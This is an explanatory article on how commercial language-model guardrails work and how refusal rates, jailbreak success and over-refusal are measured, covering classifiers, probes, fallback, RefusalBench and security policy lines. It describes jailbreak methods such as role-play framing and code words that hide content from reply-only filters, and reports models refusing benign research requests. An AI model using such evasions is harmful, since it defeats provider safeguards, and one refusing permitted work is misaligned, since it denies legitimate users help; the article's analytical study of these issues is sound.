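# Guardrails in commercial language models: what they refuse and how well the refusals hold

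## How a commercial system comes to refuse a request

A guardrail is any measure that a company selling access to an AI system uses to stop it from producing prohibited output. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and answer a prompt by producing a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. This initial training gives a model no particular tendency to refuse requests, so it continues a request for a poison recipe as it would any other text. Refusals come from later work on the model and from other software that the provider runs around it.

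Both companies start from a written policy. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm. To enforce their policies, providers train the model to decline what is prohibited and add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read a request or an output and decide whether to block it. Before a release, Anthropic tests the model's answers against the policy with clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grades.

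Policy, training and filters can produce different results for the same request. A policy may allow a nurse to ask about fatal doses of a painkiller, but the model may decline because of what it learned from similar-looking requests. Or the model may produce an acceptable answer that a classifier then blocks. Both are over-refusals, in which the system declines a request that the provider's policy is meant to allow. If the policy prohibits the request, the system is working as designed when it refuses. Customers often cannot tell which of these caused a refusal.

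Anthropic and OpenAI both described their guardrails in 2026. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model, classifiers and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the guardrails for its model GPT-6 Astra, gives nearly the same list: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. Any single layer will miss some prohibited requests, so the hope is that another layer will catch them. This works only to the extent that the layers miss different requests, since a second filter adds little if it misses the same ones as the first.

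### Training a model to decline

Developers train a model to refuse prohibited requests through a form of reinforcement learning. They assemble example requests, some that the policy allows, some that it prohibits and many that are borderline. The model writes several answers to each, and a grader, which may be a person or another model, scores them using the policy. A polite refusal scores much higher than a full answer if the request is prohibited, and much lower if it is permitted. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more probable. After many rounds, the model tends to decline requests that resemble those for which refusals scored high.

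Training gives the model a general tendency to refuse certain kinds of request, not a list of forbidden phrases. The training would be useless if this tendency didn't extend to wordings the model had never seen, but extending it also causes errors. The model refuses harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, and it may answer a prohibited request in an unfamiliar form. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, the company's recent models also reason at length before they reply, which helps them follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them.

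Older refusal training taught models either to comply in full or to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this works badly for dual-use requests, where the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, as in much of biology and computer security. A general answer to such a request may be harmless, while a detailed one may not be. Because the person's intent is hidden, a model with only two options has to base its decision on a guess about that intent.

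OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a user who asks for the exact electrical specification of a circuit to ignite fireworks at a distance. The older model o3, which was trained with refusal training, treated the request as innocent and gave the calculations and a list of parts. GPT-5 declined to give the specification. It pointed the user to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

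OpenAI calls the second kind of reply a safe completion, meaning a response that helps as far as policy allows and leaves out the prohibited part. Two grading rules produce it. A response that violates the policy loses marks, with larger deductions for worse violations. A response that stays within the policy gains marks for helpfulness, either because it does what the user asked or because it declines informatively and suggests safe alternatives. For the fireworks request, the full specification loses marks, a bare apology is safe but gains few, and the partial answer scores highest. The grader judges what the response contains, so the model no longer has to decide whether the user means harm.

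OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. The two models differ in much besides their safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments are stronger evidence, and their results went in the same direction. OpenAI wrote the policy and did the scoring for both the experiments and the product comparison. A drawback of the method is that a licensed display operator who asked for the calculation in the example would not get it. The method also still requires someone to decide how much detail is too much.

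### One question on its way through the layers

Suppose a user uploads the login code of a small online shop, asks whether anyone could get past the password check, and wants a working demonstration. The user could be the shop's own programmer or a thief with a copy of the code. Under the scheme Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, fixing a simple flaw is benign work. The company expects to block requests to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, even though security professionals do this daily. According to Anthropic, whether the work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", neither of which is stated in the request.

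A provider can get a little of the missing context from the user's account. It may have checked the user's identity and work and granted verified access, which loosens the guardrails. The account may also show signs of trouble. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of security requests, and its monitoring systems take in wider context. Two people can therefore type the same question about the same shop and get different answers, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

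The system next checks the request itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened each prompt to Fable 5 for subjects including security, biology and chemistry, and that a flagged prompt never reached the model. If the shop question passes, the user notices nothing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same publisher, reports that the checks on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, cover everything the model reads. A file, a stored memory or a search result can therefore trigger the filter even when the question looks harmless.

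If a question gets through, the model responds as it was trained to. It may answer in full, refuse, or give a safe completion. Here, a safe completion might explain the weak line in the login code and how to repair it, but leave out the demonstration. In each case, the user sees a conversational reply in the model's usual style. This is the only layer likely to give the user a reason specific to the question.

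The reply can then pass through a further classifier. The first version of Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, judged requests and replies separately. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what to allow and what to block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a weakness in judging requests and replies separately. A user can set up a code in the request so that innocent words in the reply stand for dangerous ones, and the reply then looks harmless to a filter that checks only the reply. To address this, Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier, which checks both together. If this layer blocks the shop answer, the user gets a refusal or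 a substitute, even though the model was able to write the answer.

Reading every exchange with a capable classifier is expensive. The exchange classifier raised computing costs by 50 per cent, and Anthropic looked for something cheaper to run in front of it. The answer came from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce the next fragment and then discards. A probe is a very small classifier that reads those numbers. In the simplest version, a linear probe, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

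score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned from harmful and harmless examples. The probe raises a flag when the score exceeds a set threshold. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this design by Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and their co-authors, describes a cascade in which a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation. A false alarm at the first stage takes some computing time, but the user with the shop question sees no refusal unless the second stage agrees, so the first stage can have a low threshold. Anthropic reports that the whole arrangement adds roughly 1 per cent to computation, compared with 23.7 per cent for its first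 generation. It also reports that, in its own tests, the probe and the external classifier catch partly different things, as a layered design requires.

The provider chooses the final threshold and can set it low enough that the system also refuses some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that fewer harmful requests get through. The shop question could well be among the probably harmless requests refused.

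A system can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, sends blocked security requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. When Anthropic introduced fallback with Fable 5, it said it would inform users every time it happened. So the owner of the shop code sees a notice and then a reply from Opus 4.8, which has its own safety training and may help, help in part or decline. The substitute may be nearly as good for everyday questions, but the user may get a worse answer when the code has a subtle flaw.

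The last layer works on stored records after the conversation. In 2025, Anthropic described using some classifiers to block in real time and more powerful ones to search past traffic for signs of abuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a step Anthropic has added on its newest models. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and the model rates the exchange. The rating includes the kind of harm, if any, whether the model refused, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Like the probe, this step takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Business Today reports in *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* that users do not see these ratings and that a rating cannot itself block anything.

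Zhang and colleagues report that, on Fable 5, the ratings flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures measure agreement between two AI systems and could hide errors that both make. If a million conversations included a thousand harmful ones, the ratings would flag about 780 of those, along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. This is why the rating carries a priority score, and why a flag on the shop owner's conversation would be weak evidence that it was harmful.

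### Why the same model behaves differently in different places

A customer can reach a model through the provider's chat application or through a programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests and receive replies. Both may use the same model, but they differ in who writes the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The provider writes them for its chat application, while the customer's developers usually write them when using the API. The instructions for a shopping assistant will be very different from those for a medical reference tool. OpenAI trains its models to give such instructions priority over what the user types.

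What happens to a stopped task can also depend on how the user reaches the model. Besides its misuse filters, OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself when it uses software tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI says the task stops if it is running through the API. The company warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

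OpenAI also sets tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It applies these limits partly through the model's training and partly through protections in the surrounding system.

Verified access makes the largest difference to what a model will refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong guardrails on security and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the security verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The product's narrow purpose partly replaces a check on the customer. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking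 risks in check*, OpenAI's default Astra handled secure code review at its launch in September 2026 but did not create exploits, and trusted users in the company's Daybreak programme were to be allowed more later.

A claim that "the model refuses" or "the model can do this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setting. Some of the security results that OpenAI published for Astra describe the model with Daybreak access, not the version most customers get. OpenAI's tests of how well Astra resists manipulation leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of protection. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the opposite problem, which outside testers had with Fable 5. The system refused some of their test questions and sent others to Opus 4.8, so a total score would have mixed the work of two models with the effect of a filter.

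### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets output the guardrails were meant to stop. For example, a restaurant's chatbot might be instructed to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. It declines when a visitor asks for the recipe directly, but when the visitor asks for a short play in which a cook teaches an apprentice to make the sauce, it writes a script that contains the recipe. If the restaurant also runs a filter that recognises the ingredients and blocks the script, the visitor has got round the model's training, but the attempt has failed against the system as a whole because the visitor never receives the recipe.

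A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of prohibited requests. Providers worry about these most, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it for each new question. Definitions vary in strictness. Anthropic in one place describes strategies that work across many queries. In an earlier document, it was most concerned about techniques that yield detailed and accurate information on most questions within a field. A report that testers found "no universal jailbreak" is a stronger claim under the looser definition, since more techniques would have counted.

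Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get round a model's rules. It differs from prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for a user, who is usually the victim.

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a system's guardrails in order to find weaknesses. The restaurant would be red-teaming if it paid a friend to try to coax recipes out of the chatbot before opening day. AI companies use their own staff, contractors, members of the public who submit findings, and government bodies. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Much red-teaming is now automated. OpenAI uses attacker models to write prompts designed to defeat its other models, and trains new models on the results.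 Half the prompts in its fixed test set come from an attacker that supplied no training material, because a model that resists the attacks it was trained on may still fail against new ones.

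## What a refusal rate measures and what it leaves out

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a system declines. A rate of 30 per cent could come from a system that declines exactly the requests its provider prohibits, if those make up 30 per cent of the test. It could also come from a system that declines harmless questions and answers dangerous ones. Researchers and providers use several narrower measures to tell such systems apart.

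| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refused requests ÷ all requests | How often does the system decline? |
| Over-refusal rate | Refused requests that policy allows ÷ all requests that policy allows | How often does it turn away legitimate users? |
| Safe completion rate | Responses that stay within policy ÷ all responses tested | How often does it keep prohibited content out of its replies? |
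| Attack success rate | Attempts (or prohibited requests) that yield prohibited output ÷ all attempts (or requests) | How often does an attack work? |
| Success in withstanding n attempts | Prohibited requests for which all n attempts fail ÷ all prohibited requests tested | Does the guardrail hold against someone who keeps trying? |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Working time until red-teamers find one | How much skilled effort does a general break take? |

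The name "safe completion rate" is slightly misleading, because OpenAI checks only that the model's response and actions stay within policy. A flat refusal passes, as does a helpful partial answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The rate therefore needs a second measure, and OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

Attack success rates from different studies are often hard to compare. Some studies try each prohibited request once, while others try it many times and keep the best result, which gives a higher figure for the same system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing such figures to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable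 quantities and measure them accurately. A jailbreak that succeeds on 65 per cent of an easy set of requests may not be better than one that succeeds on 40 per cent of a hard set.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's guardrails. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time they needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but the number of hours is still small. Computer Weekly describes an increase from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, and a 40-fold increase from ten minutes would be less than seven hours. The result also depends on who is searching, since experienced testers bring techniques that worked on earlier systems.

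Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports red-teaming hours and a discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. The rate counts queries only from testers whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time, because Anthropic wanted to exclude people who might have joined its bounty programme for other purposes. Counting every query would give a lower discovery rate for the same system.

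### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest:

harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

If a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, and it receives 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, it will block 99 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. If the error rate on harmless requests fell to 0.1 per cent, the classifier would still block about 1,000 of them to stop the same 99 harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests could lead to and how much the refusals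 hinder legitimate users.

The overall refusal rate in this example is 1.01 per cent. It would be 1.00 per cent if the classifier missed every harmful request and made the same mistakes on harmless ones. A refusal rate on live traffic therefore mostly measures over-refusal and shows almost nothing about how many harmful requests the system catches. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's system, reported that an improved design had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which would mean 17,400 wrongful blocks per million harmless requests.

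Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful requests than live traffic does. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the same classifier would block 495 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its blocks would be correct. This figure is higher than in live traffic only because more of the requests are harmful.

### Many attempts at the same request

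An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 99 per cent chance of withstanding each attempt has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of withstanding all of 100 attempts. OpenAI uses this stricter measure in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. An attacker model can adjust its approach after each reply, and GPT-6 Astra passes for a given number of attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every one.

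Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose 10 requests out of 100 each succeed a tenth of the time, while the other 90 never succeed. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at every request, only about 10 per cent of the requests will have succeeded, while the formula gives 63 per cent. Such differences between requests can only make the true figure lower than the formula's. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the problem in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, the average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the pattern of success across individual prompts changed greatly.

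Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it, so the next success may take only one attempt. Providers can limit repeated attempts by closing accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic graders, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A hundred attempts may therefore be easier to make in a laboratory than against a real service.

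### RefusalBench

The most direct evidence that a refusal rate can mislead comes from biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared how 19 models respond to research questions on protein design. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, is interested in automated research, where one refusal can halt a chain of software steps.

The main test has 141 prompts in 47 matched bundles. Each bundle contains three versions of one task, each with a different target protein. In one bundle, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to the target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Because the task stays the same, differences in refusal should reflect how risky the target appears.

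In May 2026, the team sent each prompt to each model five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Other language models graded the 13,389 responses. The paper uses the term "strict refusal" inconsistently, but its results for individual models count both direct refusals and responses that deflect to a different task. By that count, strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

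A separate set of 15 control prompts explicitly asked for help in making something more harmful and gave no medical or defensive purpose, so any well-calibrated model should refuse them. Seven models, including the four from Anthropic, refused all 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one. These three answered almost everything, so a low refusal rate on the main test meant little for them.

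To measure how well a model tells the versions apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

J is 0 for a model that refuses dual-use and benign prompts equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt. The results for seven of the models show how far J and the refusal rate can diverge.

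| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 100% |
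| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the higher overall rate did not reflect better handling of those prompts. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression.

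The evidence does not fully support that judgement. A provider may widen its safety margin to make jailbreaks harder, and RefusalBench did not test jailbreaks. A model also probably should not refuse every dual-use prompt, because the prompts have a legitimate research context and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment. No independent experts checked which of these refusals were justified.

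Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with the control prompts in place of the dual-use ones, which avoids this problem. This raises J for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.132 to 0.922. Grok 4.20 remains first and Kimi K2.6 remains near the bottom, so both calculations support the claim that refusal rates misrank models. The order of the models in between depends heavily on which calculation is used.

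Even the rate for benign prompts is an average over very different tasks. Anthropic's models refused 10.1 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 per cent of those to design an enzyme. A laboratory choosing a model would need the refusal rate for its own kind of work.

### Graders that mislabel responses

Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model decide which ones are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four such graders with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from using five attack methods on four models whose parameters anyone can download. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance.

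People had labelled only responses that a different automatic grader had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, so the four graders would probably do better on an ordinary mix. The finding is still serious for attack studies, because they count an attack as successful when a grader marks the response as harmful.

Repeated attempts make grading errors a bigger problem. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless response in a thousand as harmful, a model that gave 10,000 harmless responses would appear to have failed about ten times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of responses marked harmful that really are harmful. With a precision of 50 per cent, a reported rate of 40 per cent would fall to 20 per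 cent.

Grading errors can also inflate a refusal rate. In a smaller follow-up to RefusalBench, one of three graders gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1 per cent of the responses it judged, although many were long technical answers. When Weidener and colleagues counted that label as a refusal, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3 per cent of requests in one condition. When they did not, the figure was 15.0 per cent.

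### Partial answers

A score that records only refusal or compliance doesn't fit partial answers, such as the safe completions that OpenAI trains its models to give. Counting these answers as refusals makes a system look overcautious, while counting them as compliance makes it look unsafe.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a low refusal rate, but it gave full answers to only 16.2 per cent of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts and partial answers to 64.3 per cent. Nine of the 18 leading models in the test had both a low refusal rate and a substantial share of partial answers. Weidener and colleagues did not establish whether those partial answers would help an attacker. A partial answer could be anything from a full procedure with a disclaimer to harmless background information.

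Scoring partial answers by severity can change a result considerably. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on three commercial models. They obtained an attack success rate of 22.6 per cent with a yes-or-no score and 52.7 per cent when they weighted partial answers by severity. Because the higher figure includes partial answers, it does not mean that more than half the attempts produced a complete prohibited answer.

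Averages over many prompts can also hide inconsistent behaviour. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps a task fixed and changes the user's apparent intent from benign to dual-use to malicious. Some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the versions, and minor paraphrases could reverse a model's decision. A user who gets a refusal may therefore get an answer by slightly rewording the request, even without trying to bypass the guardrails.

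### Tests that models have outgrown

A fixed test stops being useful for comparing models once they all pass nearly all of it. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests because its models had come close to the maximum on the earlier ones. Even a perfect score can be consistent with a failure rate of several per cent. RefusalBench gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 95.1 to 100 per cent for a model that refused all 75 attempts at the control prompts.

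The way harder tests are built can skew their results. OpenAI built its new set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Its fixed jailbreak test targets the weaknesses of earlier GPT models, which score badly partly for that reason. A new model with different weaknesses could score better without being more robust overall. The older models remain at a disadvantage even though OpenAI used an attacker that supplied no training material.

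### Testing the model without its filters

OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that its jailbreak tests cover only one layer of protection. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests how much other layers can matter. It compared several configurations on a random sample of red-teaming prompts. The attack success rate was about 16 per cent for a model without safety training and 14 per cent for the trained model. It fell to 2 per cent when Anthropic added a classifier for requests, and to 0.5 per cent with a second classifier for replies.

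A test of the trained model alone would therefore have given an attack success rate 28 times higher than a test of the full system. The prompts were fixed, but a real attacker would adapt to each configuration, so the gap could be different in practice. Testing without the classifiers also leaves out the harmless requests they block, so the product may appear both easier to attack and less restrictive than it is.

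Testing through a provider's API covers more of the product but makes it harder to tell which part refused. In RefusalBench, 99.8 per cent of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, for safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a few standard refusal messages and treat their results as measuring Anthropic's whole service.

Their follow-up with different standing instructions supports this reading. With instructions to refuse if in doubt, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from zero to 86.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4 and 100 per cent under all four sets of instructions, as one would expect if a filter outside the model made most of the decisions.

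## Where providers draw the line on security questions

When a software company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out which flaw it repairs. An administrator does this to judge how urgently to install the patch, and an attacker does it to write an exploit against machines that don't have the patch yet. Both may ask a language model the same question about the same two files. The difference is whether the owner of the target system has authorised the work. Nothing in the text can prove this, because an attacker can also claim to have the owner's permission or upload a letter granting it.

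Providers therefore rely on what they can check, which is the kind of activity a request involves and, to some extent, who holds the account. Anthropic and OpenAI use both.

### Anthropic's four classes

Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026 after a suspension, then published a list of what the model's security classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four classes, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless.

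| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; hiding malicious code from antivirus software; sabotaging a power or water system | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses); writing exploits; finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
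| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding and debugging; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Even the prohibited class includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection tools and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and often feature in real attacks. Activities in this class are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The high-risk class consists largely of what security professionals do every day, and Anthropic blocks it because it cannot tell an authorised tester from an intruder.

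Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify as allowed or blocked. Security specialists have long held that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic agrees. It therefore aims to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, such as very complex ones that usually require a top expert. It also blocks the automatic generation of exploits, because an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

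This boundary moves even when the requests stay the same. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain type of flaw, searching for that type becomes low-risk. The rule is also difficult to apply because the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

The classes describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what users experience. Taking malware apart is benign under the July scheme, but Anthropic warned in the October 2026 version of *Cyber Verification Program* that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. It invited professionals whose work the classifiers blocked to apply for verified access. The upper part of the scheme has changed less. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Help Net Security.

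### OpenAI's line for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's written rule depends on authorisation. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, as OpenAI summarises it for security customers, prohibits using its services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. The policy therefore allows a penetration test only with the client's consent.

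Because a classifier cannot detect consent, the guardrails follow a rougher rule based on the type of work. OpenAI intends the default version of Astra for reviewing and patching code, threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) and general defence. It reserves penetration testing and exploit development for customers with the higher level of verified access. This default line is roughly the same as Anthropic's, although Anthropic's list is more detailed.

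OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, sets out what the guardrails most need to prevent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the "Critical" threshold for security. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the computer's hardened browser opened a file.

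An ordinary test of a small company's network is far below the Critical threshold, but OpenAI still restricts it to verified customers. The effect is similar to that of Anthropic's "safety margin", though OpenAI does not use the term. Before launch, OpenAI said it expected Astra's guardrails to create more friction than it ultimately intended.

OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. *Path to Astra* does not explain how OpenAI makes this assessment, or whether users can find out about it and appeal. A researcher who studies attacks will ask many of the same questions as an attacker, so an assessment based on past conversations could restrict some of the people who most need the model.

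OpenAI has also moved the line because of weaknesses elsewhere in its guardrails. In November 2026 it released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to their system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. Presumably they now refuse more, so that a successful jailbreak is less likely to reach the most dangerous material.

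PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that, with GPT-6.2, OpenAI began selling to the public capabilities comparable to those it had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The underlying models may well be comparable, but OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 with standard guardrails for everyone without its higher level of verified access. Attackers would have to get past those guardrails to have the same tools as vetted defenders.

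### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes a diagram that arranges requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. The classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a safety margin of probably benign requests next to them. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the classifier would block many more harmless requests.

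The four classes describe activities, while the margin depends on where Anthropic sets the classifier's threshold. The margin covers much of the low-risk class and extends into the benign one, so it can catch an ordinary debugging request that resembles an attack. Anthropic can change the margin's size without reclassifying any activity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a change to the biology classifier, which then blocked far fewer benign requests than at launch.

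A margin between the blocking threshold and the level of real danger also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent harm, requests that deserve 70 or more are dangerous, and the provider sets the threshold at 40. If a user disguises a dangerous request so that its score falls from 80 to 55, the classifier still blocks it. With a threshold of 70, the disguise would have worked. The same disguise could get a borderline request through by lowering its score from 60 to 35, but the user would gain much less.

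Because classifiers make mistakes, a provider that wants to miss fewer dangerous requests must block more harmless ones. This margin is worthwhile if missing a dangerous request does far more harm than blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's argument for a margin depends on this comparison, although the company does not state it outright.

The argument can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

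p × M > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as:

p > B ÷ (B + M)

If answering a harmful request does 999 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block every request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. About 999 in every 1,000 requests just above that threshold would be harmless. The ratio is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much damage each mistake does, but the example shows how a provider could reasonably block requests that are almost certainly harmless.

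#### How good the classifier could be

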